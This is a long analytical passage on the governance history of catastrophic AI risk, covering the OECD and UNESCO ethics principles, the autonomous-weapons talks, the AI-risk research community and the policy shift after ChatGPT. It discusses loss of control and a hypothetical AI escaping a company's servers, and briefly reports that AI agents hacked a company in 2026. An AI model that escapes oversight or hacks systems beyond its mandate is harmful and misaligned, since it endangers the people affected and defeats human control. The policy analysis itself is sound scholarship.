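UN disaster officials have since begun to consider AI alongside older hazards. In 2023 the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, published a briefing note on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential. The background review they commissioned for it, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), lists "uncontrollable" or "unaligned" AI with nuclear war, asteroids, climate change and pandemics as possible existential risks.

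In a 2025 study cited in the review, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh judged that asteroids and volcanoes had little potential to end humanity. He was less sure about AI and other human-made dangers, and thought they warranted work on prevention. If he is right, the UN's asteroid arrangements cover one of the less likely causes of extinction.

Sundaram and Mani also find that such risks are usually governed separately by type of hazard, rather than by how much damage they could do. The Biological Weapons Convention, for instance, covers a small attack as well as one that might kill a tenth of humanity. This approach suits a danger that already has a treaty or committee, but catastrophic AI risk had neither before 2023.

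Researchers have not agreed on the odds of a catastrophic volcanic eruption, even though eruptions have left a long geological record. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an eruption this century at 1 in 10,000. Mani and a colleague have argued that the chance of an eruption that threatens civilisation is as high as 1 in 6, though the two figures probably describe events of different severity.

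Both reviewers work at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so the United Nations was partly hearing from people who had been giving these warnings for years. Their review is at step two of the scale because UN officials requested it but member states did not have to agree with it.

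## The framing of AI as a question of ethics and fairness

Most international bodies took up AI as a question of ethics. The people who worked on AI ethics were mostly concerned with discrimination, privacy and unexplained decisions, although ethics is broad enough to include the survival of humanity. By contrast, the United Nations treated asteroids as a matter for its outer space committee, so astronomers and space agencies dealt with them.

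Framing an issue means defining it in a way that draws attention to some causes, victims and remedies and away from others. In 1993 the communication scholar Robert Entman identified four parts of framing: defining a problem, identifying its cause, making a moral judgement and recommending a remedy. Suppose a bank's software turns down too many loan applicants from one district. Officials who see AI as a question of fairness will call this discrimination, blame biased data, and want an audit and a right of appeal. They will consult lawyers, statisticians and groups that represent borrowers. Officials worried about loss of control would care more about whether the bank could tell that its software had the wrong objective and could still correct it. They would consult computer scientists who study that problem. In 2018, however, they would have had trouble finding a system that could do much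 harm if people lost control of it.

*WHO and artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of the World Health Organization, distinguishes between "strong" and "weak" narratives about AI. Strong narratives present AI as human-like or as a force that will transform the world, and the most extreme involve superintelligence and existential risk. Weak narratives are about particular applications. Policy documents often mix the two. The OECD's 2019 Recommendation, for instance, opens with AI's "far-reaching" effects on whole societies, but its principles are mostly suited to particular products.

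### The wording of the principles

| Theme | OECD, 2019 | UNESCO, 2021 | Harm mainly in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | "non-discrimination and equality" | Avoid "discriminatory or biased applications and outcomes" | A hiring or lending system that treats one group worse |
| Transparency | People can "challenge" an outcome that harms them | People should be "fully informed" when AI affects a decision | A refusal that nobody explains |
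| Accountability | Those who build or run a system answer for its "proper functioning" | Responsibility should "ultimately be attributable to AI actors" | An injury for which nobody accepts liability |
| Safety | No "unreasonable safety risk" | Avoid "unwanted harms" and "vulnerabilities to attack" | An accident or a hacked system |

The last column is an interpretation, but the OECD's text supports it. The text lists privacy, digital security, safety and bias among the risks that developers and users should manage. Most of the remedies also work only after something has gone wrong and depend on a victim who can complain, so they suit harms such as a refused loan much better than human extinction.

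UNESCO's recommendation has a sentence about the long term, which concerns how AI might change people's sense of their own experience, agency and dignity. This is a serious subject, but it has little to do with human survival.

### Clauses that could have covered loss of control

The OECD's safety principle is broad enough to cover catastrophe. It states that AI systems should function appropriately in normal use, in foreseeable use or misuse, and in "other adverse conditions", without posing an unreasonable safety risk, and a system that might kill everyone poses such a risk. But the principle works like product safety law, in which each developer or operator is responsible for its own system and for the uses it can foresee. Loss of control would probably involve behaviour that nobody foresaw, and perhaps several companies in a race that none of them could slow down alone.

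In 2024 the OECD added a clause on overriding and decommissioning AI systems under this principle. The ethics framework could therefore accommodate the concern once governments wanted to include it.

UNESCO's negotiators also came close to addressing catastrophic risk. They wanted a human to make the final decision where the effects might be "irreversible or difficult to reverse", and wrote that people should not, as a rule, hand life-and-death decisions to AI systems. Extinction would be irreversible, but the clause applies to decisions that people hand to a machine. It doesn't cover loss of control, in which a machine acts in ways nobody authorised.

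Japan's draft guidelines on AI research and development came closest to addressing catastrophic risk. A government-appointed conference published them in July 2017 "for international discussions", and controllability was one of their nine principles. Developers were to test systems in a closed environment, such as a laboratory or sandbox, before releasing them, and to consider whether people or other trustworthy AI systems could supervise a system effectively and, if necessary, shut it down, disconnect it or repair it. Someone worried about general AI might have written much the same list, but the drafters were thinking mainly of the narrow systems already in use and did not present controllability as a way to prevent extinction.

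Japan included controllability among the principles it proposed to the G7 at Takamatsu in 2016. Neither the OECD's principles nor those the G20 adopted under Japan's presidency listed it separately. No public record seems to explain why. Other governments may have thought that safety and human determination covered it. Japan may also have lost interest, since the seven "social principles" it adopted at home in 2019 do not include controllability either.

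### What reviewers found in the principles documents

By 2019 there were so many sets of AI ethics principles that researchers began to survey their contents. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) analysed 84 documents, 88 per cent of them released after 2016. Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 prominent documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*, published in January 2020, and the philosopher Thilo Hagendorff compared 22.

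| Review | Documents | Most common themes | Long-term or existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84 | Transparency 73; justice and fairness 68; avoiding harm 60; responsibility 60; privacy 47 | No category for it |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 | Fairness 36; privacy 35; accountability 35; transparency 34 | "Long-term effects" of any kind in about a third |
| Hagendorff | 22 | Privacy 18; fairness 18; accountability 17; transparency 16; safety 16 | Reported as missing |

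Jobin and colleagues found that harm in the documents mostly meant discrimination, violation of privacy or bodily injury. Their sample included texts by people worried about much worse harms, such as the OpenAI charter and a report on the malicious use of AI from Oxford, Cambridge and elsewhere, but none of their eleven headings was specifically for catastrophe. A call to prevent extinction would most naturally fall under "non-maleficence", along with calls for ordinary safety and security. Jobin and colleagues listed aligning AI with human values, which is close to the problem of control, as one way of doing good.

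Hagendorff is the only one of these reviewers to draw attention to the absence. He covered 21 guidelines in the 2019 preprint of *The Ethics of AI Ethics* and wrote that none discussed a malevolent general AI or existential threats. He called this the "most striking" omission.

Hagendorff's own sample contradicts his claim. It included the Asilomar AI Principles, which the Future of Life Institute published in 2017. One of these principles states that people must plan for AI's risks, "especially catastrophic or existential risks", and another is about systems that improve themselves. The sample also included the OpenAI charter, which is entirely about general AI, and a 2016 draft by the IEEE, an association of engineers, which had a whole section on general AI and superintelligence. Hagendorff's rule was to ignore passing mentions in long documents but count them in very short ones, and by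 his count the Asilomar principles have 646 words and the charter 441.

The journal version, Hagendorff's *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2020), repeats that general AI is missing from the guidelines but no longer treats this as the most striking gap. He now thought the omission could be justified because the technology was "purely speculative", though he added that guidelines might consider banning some research on it.

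The intergovernmental texts therefore did omit catastrophic risk, but not every text on AI ethics did. The Asilomar principles had considerable scientific support. Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* lists 1,200 signatories from AI and robotics research and 2,342 others, but no intergovernmental body seems to have adopted its language on catastrophe. The IEEE dropped its draft section on general AI from the 2019 edition. The European Parliament also dropped the subject between draft and final text, and the Commission's expert group very nearly did.

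### How the same language spread

Copying probably helped the same few themes spread from one document to the next. The G20, for example, took its principles from the OECD, and the OECD took the phrase "trustworthy AI" from the Commission's expert group. A few texts also had a disproportionate influence. *Worldwide AI ethics*, a later review of 200 documents, names the OECD's Recommendation and the Commission's guidelines among the most cited in the field.

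The choice of experts also mattered. Governments that wanted ethical guidelines naturally invited people who worked on ethics, law and human rights, along with companies that would have to follow the guidelines. Hagendorff's explanation is nearly the opposite. He thinks general AI was missing because computer scientists wrote most of the guidelines, and he claims that "real" experts considered the idea rather absurd. Surveys of AI researchers don't fit this well, since concern about extreme outcomes was fairly common among them. Neither explanation fits the Commission's group exactly, because many of its members came from industry. But under both explanations, few of the people invited had worked on catastrophic risk.

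The third was that later negotiators started from what others had already agreed. Council of Europe (2020) reviewed 116 documents for the Council's AI committee, which was preparing a treaty. Two of the three researchers who wrote the Jobin paper carried out the review, and they again found growing agreement on transparency, justice, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, although no principle appeared in all 116. This was useful to a committee looking for common ground, but a subject in only a handful of documents, however important, would not show up as common ground.

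Copying explains the shared phrases better than the shared priorities, some of which may have arisen independently. Drafters in different countries were reading about the same scandals and would probably have put fairness near the top of the list anyway.

### Human control in the weapons talks

The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons were the one place where states negotiated over human control of AI itself. Campaigners had popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013, and delegates spent years discussing what it should require. It could require a commander to approve each target, or only to choose where and when a weapon may attack. It could also require that an operator be able to cancel an attack under way.

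The laws of war largely determined which of these questions came up. Those who plan an attack must distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian losses out of proportion to the military advantage, and take precautions. These duties require judgement, and courts can try only people for getting it wrong. The guiding principles of 2019 therefore keep humans responsible for decisions to use weapons. States also agreed that policymakers should not "anthropomorphize" the technology, which would have made it awkward to discuss machines with aims of their own.

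Control in this sense is different from control over powerful AI in general. A weapon that attacks without anyone's approval may violate the laws of war even if its owners can switch it off at any time. The talks would not have covered a general AI that escaped from a company's servers unless someone had put it in a weapon.

China came nearest to joining the two ideas. In a working paper of April 2018, it proposed five characteristics that would define an unacceptable autonomous weapon. Two of them were that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, and that it could learn and expand its capabilities "in a way exceeding human expectations". Both are main features of loss of control. But the paper concerned individual weapons, and few if any real weapons have all five characteristics. A ban on that basis would have restricted China very little, so the definition may reflect diplomatic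 caution more than fear of losing control of machines.

### Did fairness crowd catastrophe out?

A stronger claim is that attention to fairness pushed catastrophic risk off the agenda. This would be true only if officials had limited time, spent it on fairness, and would otherwise have spent it on catastrophic risk. The last condition is the weakest, because officials who had never heard of biased algorithms might have turned to jobs, trade or data protection instead.

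AI ethics documents had room to cover catastrophic risk alongside fairness. The Asilomar principles cover privacy, fairness and existential risk in 646 words. The OECD's Recommendation has about 3,250 words by Hagendorff's count, so a sentence on loss of control would have fitted easily. In 2023 the Bletchley Declaration mentioned bias, privacy and fairness as well as "catastrophic" harm. Experts' time was more limited than space, but the European Commission's expert group spent some of it arguing over general AI and then cut the passage, so lack of time does not explain that omission.

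Fairness may also have crowded out catastrophe because some experts thought that talking about catastrophe would damage work on fairness. In 2016 Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo warned in *Nature* that fears about AI's future were drawing attention away from the systems already in use. Several experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in August 2022, held a similar view. One acknowledged that Bostrom and Tegmark had "wonderful stories", but said that a danger that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one. Officials who took such advice would have left extinction out on purpose, even if they had room for it.

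### The dispute over present and future harms

Governments, especially those with few experts, had good reason to deal with documented harms such as bias first. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classified faces by sex. It misclassified lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent of the time, but darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time. Harms like this had identifiable victims, developers could measure them and try to fix them, and laws against discrimination already existed, none of which was true of general AI in 2018.

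*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harms of existing AI can make other existential risks worse, so work on one may help with the other. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), writing for AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on present harms, suggest that human rights violations could have this effect by weakening democracy, which would leave countries unable to coordinate against a threat to everyone's survival. Despite this link, they think people focused on present harms and people focused on extinction are at odds, because those who multiply even a small chance of extinction by the number of all future generations will put it above any present injustice.

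That is a good objection to one way of setting priorities, but someone can worry about extinction without setting priorities that way, simply because the 8 billion people alive today would die.

Critics also object to who sets the priorities. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* presents existential risk as largely the concern of wealthy parties in the global North, who pay too little attention to people already suffering elsewhere. But the ethics principles also came mostly from rich countries. Jobin and colleagues found no document issued by an African or South American country on its own.

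The most serious accusation is that talk of extinction serves the AI industry. In an April 2026 article, AlgorithmWatch compares AI companies with tobacco companies, which decided in 1953 to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. It argues that AI executives do something new by advertising a future danger so that present harms look small and only they seem able to control the technology. Loi and colleagues add that this danger is convenient for companies to discuss because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it kills everyone.

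Companies clearly have a motive to steer attention toward distant problems and away from immediate regulation. But AlgorithmWatch dates this strategy to 2023, so it cannot explain why catastrophic risk stayed off intergovernmental agendas before then. AlgorithmWatch's article also claims that US government documents from 2016 never list the collapse of society among AI's risks, although the White House report of that year mentioned extinction.

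During the principles era, most large companies talked about ethics rather than extinction. Google, Microsoft and IBM published principles on subjects such as fairness and accountability, and Hagendorff accused the industry of using ethics to persuade legislators that laws were unnecessary. Critics have also accused companies of talking about extinction to avoid regulation. These accusations may both be right, in which case a company's choice of subject reveals little about whether the risk of extinction is real.

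*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. The argument is that talk of existential risk has several effects, including more hype and investment and a larger role for industry figures, and that these distract people from present harms. Supporting it requires showing that each effect exists, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it distracts people. The paper finds the causal steps doubtful. For example, ChatGPT could have brought in the investment, and the rapid development that followed could have made people more worried about extinction.

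The best evidence on whether talk of existential risk distracts from AI's immediate harms comes from three experiments on the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) recruited 10,800 people online: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated how far AI could cause various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely and how serious these were.

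People who read about existential risk became more worried about it. On a five-point scale, they rated AI's ability to cause such harm 0.28 points higher than the control group did in the first study and 0.25 points higher in the third. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. It rose by 0.18 points on the same scale in the first study and by 0.12 in the third, though the latter was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

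One result did suggest that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. In the second study, participants who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was just short of statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the third and larger study, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and could easily have been chance.

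Participants in the experiments read five headlines, far less than years of news coverage, and the experiments measured only their concern. Participants could rate two dangers highly, but a minister with limited time and a fixed budget may have to choose between them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. The experiments also test the reverse of the crowding-out claim. Although Hoes and Gilardi had a group that read only about immediate harms, the regressions they report estimate the effect of reading about existential risk.

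### The frame and the four facts

The ethics frame explains the texts of the principles era well, because it accounts for both what they contain and what they leave out. It also helps explain why there was not even an occasional review of progress towards general AI, since a committee on discrimination and privacy would have had no obvious reason to ask for one.

The exceptions also fit this pattern fairly well. When people raised human survival or general AI in texts about ethics or civil law, as in Brussels, others removed or reduced the references. These topics did better under other headings. UNICRI's meeting was about dangerous materials, the UN publications of 2020 and 2021 were about human development and global risks, and the British strategy had a passage on national security and long-term safety.

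The ethics framing cannot explain why catastrophic risk reached intergovernmental agendas in 2023. Officials were still worried about fairness that year, and UNESCO and the OECD had not abandoned their principles. Britain bypassed the framing, without replacing it, by calling a separate summit on "safety" and inviting different experts, but something else must have made it want the summit.

The idea that attention to fairness kept catastrophic risk off the agenda fits the events of 2025 worst. If it were right, catastrophic risk should have gained attention when fairness lost it, but in the United States both lost ground together. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI, which had covered discrimination as well as safety tests for the most capable models. Britain is a partial exception, because the next month it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security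 Institute, which dropped bias from its work but kept the most serious risks. Officials returned to catastrophic risk in 2026, after AI agents had hacked a company, and they could treat the hack as a security problem without deciding whether AI was mainly a question of ethics.

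## The marginal position of the researchers who warned of catastrophe

Governments that wanted advice on fair and transparent AI could turn to regulators, law faculties and campaign groups. Very few people could have advised them on losing control of general AI, and most of those people worked at a handful of small institutes that depended on private donors. Catastrophic AI risk may have stayed off intergovernmental agendas because these experts were too few or too obscure for officials to hear them, or because they hardly ever asked officials to act.

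### Epistemic communities

Political scientists use the term "epistemic community" for a network of experts who advise governments on something officials do not understand. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on the subject, Peter Haas (1992) defined its members as professionals with "recognized expertise and competence in a particular domain" and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. They share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, tests of what counts as knowledge, and a policy aim.

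One of Haas's examples is the ozone layer. Officials could not judge whether chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans were damaging it, so they relied on atmospheric scientists. Such experts explain causes, work out who would gain or lose from a policy, and rule out options that would fail. Some take jobs in ministries and international secretariats, where their views become routine. But he also thought that officials often fail to notice how little they understand, and may seek help only after a crisis or shock.

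Experts in any discipline can form an epistemic community, so the philosophers and economists in the risk community don't disqualify it. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complained that most later research had looked only at groups of scientists.

| Part of the definition | The risk community, 2015–2022 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | Preventing human extinction matters enormously | Yes |
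| Shared causal beliefs | Capable AI with a faulty objective could escape control; disagreement about when and how fast | Mostly |
| Shared tests of validity | Mainly argument and forecasts, with few experiments | Partly |
| Common policy aim | More safety research; no agreed request to governments | Barely |
| Recognised expertise | A few eminent computer scientists; most members little known | Partly |

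These verdicts are open to dispute, especially the second. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found a fragmented debate. Some papers defined the dangerous kind of AI by its consciousness or sentience, which Bostrom's argument does not require. However, the review covered anyone who had published on the subject, so it probably understates how much people at the main institutes agreed.

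The difficulty of testing the warnings was a bigger weakness. Atmospheric scientists could measure ozone, but AI researchers had no general AI to observe. Much of their reasoning was also hard for outsiders to find. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed 17 experts partly because many of the field's opinions existed only in people's heads and in "lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces". An official who asked for the evidence in 2018 would have received a popular book, some technical papers and many blog posts.

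*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a critical study, describes a community that sustains itself through its own web forums, career advice and research. Most academic disciplines also train their own members and judge their own work, but outsiders generally trust them because they have visible successes, such as bridges that stay up and accurate predictions of eclipses. The AI risk community had no comparable record.

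Disagreement alone would not necessarily have kept the community from influencing governments. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, found that the American experts who helped spread the idea of nuclear arms control were several factions with some common ground. But they did have arms control to offer as a policy.

### Numbers, money and access

The risk community grew quickly from almost nothing. Sebastian Farquhar of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in Oxford, estimated that spending on AI safety was under $2 million in 2014 and would be about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that it was about $50 million in 2020. In 2022 the charity estimated that about 400 people worldwide worked directly on preventing an AI catastrophe, with a possible range of 200 to 1,000. About three quarters of them did technical research, which leaves roughly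 100 for strategy, governance and advocacy. These estimates come from inside the community and depend on who counts as a member.

Most of the money came from a few people who had made fortunes in technology. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2019, Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank in Washington.

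The community also had close ties to the companies building AI. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the founders of DeepMind to Peter Thiel, the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute. Thiel became the first investor in DeepMind, which Campos and Schiff describe as the first company with the stated mission of developing general AI. Yudkowsky's institute had begun in 2000 with the aim of speeding up general AI, and turned to the dangers in 2005.

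The researchers who warned of catastrophe worked mainly in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and Boston, while diplomats met in Paris, Geneva, Strasbourg and New York. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, complained in 2023 that the only way to become an expert on existential risk from AI was to live in Berkeley. He made the remark in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023), a discussion on LessWrong, the community's main web forum. Another participant thought this too strong but agreed with the general point. Campos and Schiff also report the criticism that only a minority of people at the two oldest institutes had a background in technical AI research. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, was the best-known member of the wider community who did have that background.

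Yet the community could evidently reach senior officials, although often through just one or two people. Jason Matheny, who had worked at Bostrom's institute, published a paper in 2007 on reducing the risk of human extinction. In 2016 he co-chaired the task force that wrote the US government's strategic plan for AI research, a companion to the White House report that set superintelligence aside. The plan called for research on the safety of systems that might one day improve themselves. Matheny later founded the think tank in Washington and joined the White House staff in 2021.

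### The Finnish foreign ministry's project

In 2016 Finland's foreign ministry paid the Global Priorities Project, a group from the risk community, to work out what governments should do about existential risk. The project was a collaboration between the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

Twenty academics and policy-makers from five countries met in Oxford on 8 and 9 February to find concrete objectives for the next five to ten years. They came up with more than 140, according to the Future of Humanity Institute. The three they ranked highest were side events at gatherings such as Davos, a $1 million prize for alternative food supplies, and international planning for engineered pandemics. The institute reported that the researchers later took the subject to Helsinki, where a full-day workshop with several government agencies led to meetings at the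 Office of the President and with officials working on policy planning and arms control.

The project held three workshops in all, and more than 50 researchers and policy-makers helped to choose its recommendations. Farquhar, John Halstead and four colleagues published the results in 2017 as *Existential Risk*, subtitled "Diplomacy and Governance". They had narrowed the proposals down in stages:

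1. They began with 107 proposals and removed duplicates, vague ideas, ideas that only one particular actor could pursue, and ideas that did not concern the international community.
2. Each member of the team scored the remaining proposals for difficulty, value and the resources already going to them. The team kept the top 15 and added two from categories that would otherwise have disappeared.
3. They examined how each of these 17 would work and chose six.
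4. They consulted specialists on the six and made three final recommendations.

The first recommendation was to develop rules for geoengineering research. The second was to plan and rehearse internationally for severe engineered pandemics. The third was to draw international attention to existential risk in general, perhaps through a General Assembly resolution, courses for diplomats or a small UN office.

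None of the three was specific to AI, and neither were the proposals Farquhar and colleagues listed from the two previous stages. But they cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, admitted its weaknesses, and concluded that people should take the possibility of superintelligence seriously. They warned that if superintelligence arrived before researchers had solved certain technical problems, it "could itself constitute an existential risk".

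They do not seem to have explained why AI was dropped, but their method suggests two likely reasons. The first round of cuts removed ideas that mattered mainly to a single research community, and making AI systems safe looked like a task for AI researchers. They also thought it is often better to fund research and raise awareness when nobody yet knows the specific steps for dealing with a danger, and they put superintelligence among the risks for which few existing governance instruments could be used and the form of new ones was unclear.

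Geoengineering was a speculative danger too, but by early 2016 its researchers had published a set of principles and drafted a code of conduct, so diplomats would have had a text to discuss. No similar text existed on catastrophic AI risk. The Asilomar principles came out in January 2017, and even they did not specify what a foreign ministry should propose.

Farquhar and colleagues recommended building attention but warned that efforts to raise awareness are very hard to "take back". They advised anyone planning a large effort to consult widely first and to avoid alienating the researchers and technology companies whose help it would need. They also thought a skilful team could probably find private money for an advocacy group, so they did not see money as the main obstacle.

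### Exclusion or restraint

The risk community might have been absent from diplomacy because officials shut it out or because it held back. The Brussels expert group is the closest to a documented case of exclusion, since other members cut most of a passage that some members supported. The Finnish project suggests that the community held back, since a foreign ministry had invited it to propose priorities for diplomats and it did not ask for anything specifically on AI.

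Researchers who warned of catastrophe were willing to lobby diplomats about a different danger, autonomous weapons. In November 2017 Stuart Russell went to the weapons talks in Geneva and showed *Slaughterbots*, a short film about swarms of killer drones that he had made with the Future of Life Institute. The same people could have held a side event on loss of control, but they had no request for general AI as clear as the weapons ban they were seeking.

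One reason insiders gave for holding back was fear of clumsy regulation. MIRI had advised the White House in 2016 against broad regulation. If nobody knew how to make general AI safe, legislators could not write the answer into law. A bad rule might also have been hard to repeal.

Another reason was fear of starting an AI race. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, warned that even talking about an AI race for strategic advantage could be dangerous, whether or not one was under way. A defence minister who hears that superintelligence could overpower every army may conclude that their country must build it first.

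Concerns about credibility and friendships also discouraged campaigning. In August 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander explained why people worried about AI did not campaign to slow it down. He compared their situation to one in which oil companies and environmentalists belonged to the same friendly community. Safety researchers worked at the leading AI companies or hoped to, and they could lose their influence there if they campaigned publicly. A campaign might also slow the more careful companies and let the others overtake them.

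Many members of the AI alignment community preferred technical work. One participant in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* wrote that the community had few "do-ers" compared with thinkers, and that the thinkers sometimes discouraged attempts at broad outreach. Another argued that a media plan would have gone out of date every couple of years, because nobody knew which policies to ask for or which objections to answer. A third, who worked at an AI company, had expected the community's demands to grow gradually as more people were persuaded. He was surprised by how suddenly things changed and wished the community had prepared more "huge asks".

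These recollections date from 2023, so hindsight may have shaped them. Katja Grace of AI Impacts published the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* on 22 December 2022, when hardly any governments had reacted to ChatGPT, so it is better evidence. She wrote that people around her had long dismissed slowing AI down as impossible, hostile to AI researchers, or helpful to less careful developers. She disagreed, arguing that societies had held back other technologies and that persuading people of the danger was not as hard as her colleagues assumed. She would hardly have needed to make this case at such length if the community had already been lobbying governments to slow AI down.

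Restraint is also a flattering explanation, because it sounds better to have chosen not to ask than to admit that nobody would have listened. The two explanations are hard to separate, since people who expect a refusal often don't ask. Only about 100 people worked on everything except technical research, too few to follow the OECD, UNESCO, the G7 and the Council of Europe at once, even if the community had been eager to lobby.

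The restraint was also weakening before ChatGPT. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute was pressing the European Union to cover general-purpose systems in its AI law, and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance opened in Geneva to work with the United Nations.

### The critics' account

Some critics think the community had earned little deference. Campos and Schiff trace its culture to transhumanism, which welcomes the prospect of a "post-human" future, to the "rationalists" who gathered around Yudkowsky's writings on LessWrong, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good. They cite a description of the field as a "near-monoculture". In effective altruism's own 2020 survey, about 70 per cent of respondents were men and about three quarters were white. The survey also covered people who worked on global poverty and animal welfare, so it is only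 a rough guide to the risk community.

Bareis and colleagues object to the influence of wealthy backers and to a debate dominated by blogs, books and commentaries that are not peer-reviewed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* raises the question "safety for whom?", since people who speak for all humanity can avoid saying whose interests come first. Crooked Timber (2023) complained that the idea of safety behind the Bletchley Park summit was focused "hundreds of years" ahead and ignored people whom faulty systems had already denied state benefits or asylum.

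Parts of this account are wrong. Most people worried about general AI expected it within decades, not centuries. Bareis and colleagues list the investor Marc Andreessen among the influential figures spreading alarm, but in 2023 he published an essay dismissing the idea that AI would kill everyone.

The point about uniformity is stronger, because people with similar backgrounds may share blind spots and a few large donors can decide which questions researchers study. This is a good reason to have outsiders check the arguments, but it does not show that the arguments are false. The AI Impacts surveys had found similar concern among AI researchers in general.

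The critics' account also has trouble explaining the diplomatic silence, because officials could have discounted the community for its culture and donors only if they knew about them. In 2018, most diplomats had probably never heard of effective altruism. Much of the criticism dates from 2023 or later, when critics complained that the community had too much influence. Before then, obscurity was probably a bigger handicap than a bad reputation.

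The community's uniformity may still have mattered indirectly, by limiting whom its members knew. Tech Policy Press' *The AI Safety Community Exists But Its Impact Is Uncertain* notes that effective altruism has chapters around the world. But a local discussion group does not provide the access that a contact in the foreign ministry would.

### Did the community's status rise before 2023?

The researchers who warned of catastrophe had gained some standing before ChatGPT. Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures on AI in 2021, the same year as the British strategy and Matheny's move to the White House. Hendrycks writes in *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* that well-connected people at a rich person's party in 2022 were already becoming much more anxious about AI. Hendrycks cut back his technical research that year to work on outreach, and held back a finished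 paper until OpenAI released GPT-4.

The community suffered a serious blow in November 2022, when FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had become one of the community's largest donors, collapsed amid allegations of fraud. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought this had "seriously undermined the insider credibility" of the community's most powerful members, although another doubted that the public had made the connection. Governments started listening only months later, in early 2023, which suggests that they were not responding mainly to the community's reputation.

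Haas's account fits these events better. The shock of ChatGPT sent officials looking for experts, and the risk community already had organisations, arguments and people to offer. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had changed their minds about the danger, gave it prestige it had lacked. By September 2023 the advisers to Britain's new AI taskforce included Bengio and Paul Christiano, a researcher from the community. The community therefore seems to have gained most of its status as officials turned to experts, although it could not have used the opportunity without its earlier work.

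### How far marginality explains the four facts

The community was small and restrained, so few people were asking governments to discuss catastrophic risk. This helps explain why the risk was nearly absent from agendas, but not why officials rarely raised it themselves. Newspapers had reported Hawking's warning, so ministers could have asked about it without knowing anyone in Oxford.

The exceptions fit this explanation better than they fit any of the earlier ones. Bostrom and Tegmark spoke at the New York side event, Ord wrote for one UN publication and advised on another, and Tallinn sat on the Brussels expert group. The British strategy came from the country with the institutes at Oxford and Cambridge. Only the European Parliament's draft has no obvious link to the community. Catastrophic risk tended to come up where a member of the community was present, which suggests that it might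 have come up more often if there had been more members in more places.

The researchers' marginal position explains the timing less well, because their community grew over many years while governments changed course within months. It also cannot explain why attention fell in 2025, when the community was much larger and better known than in 2018. Daniel Kalish's thesis *Existential Risk* (2025), which studied the movement in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024, found that it had acquired many attributes of an epistemic community but had failed to achieve lasting influence. Kalish blames this failure mainly on competition between the two powers. Attention returned in 2026 after the hacking, not after a sudden rise in the experts' standing.

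## Surprise at AI capabilities: why ChatGPT moved governments and GPT-3 did not

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a program that writes text, in May 2020, and governments took little notice. OpenAI put ChatGPT online on 30 November 2022, and within a year governments had discussed AI at the UN Security Council and attended a summit on AI's worst dangers. It is not obvious why ChatGPT mattered so much more, since GPT-3 could already write passable essays and appeared in the middle of the principles era.

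The usual explanation is a capability surprise, a sudden upward revision of beliefs about what AI can do or soon will do. Experts may have expected slow progress and been wrong, in which case governments could not have got a better warning by asking them in 2020. Or experts may have known for years roughly what the models could do, while the officials who set agendas found out only when they tried one.

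### The three releases

GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 are all based on language models, which developers train on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The exam in the table, MMLU, has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and random guessing would get about 25 per cent of them right. The score listed for ChatGPT is that of GPT-3.5, the family of models behind it.

| | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
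|---|---|---|---|
| Release | May 2020 | 30 November 2022 | 14 March 2023 |
| Exam score | 44% | 70% | 86% |
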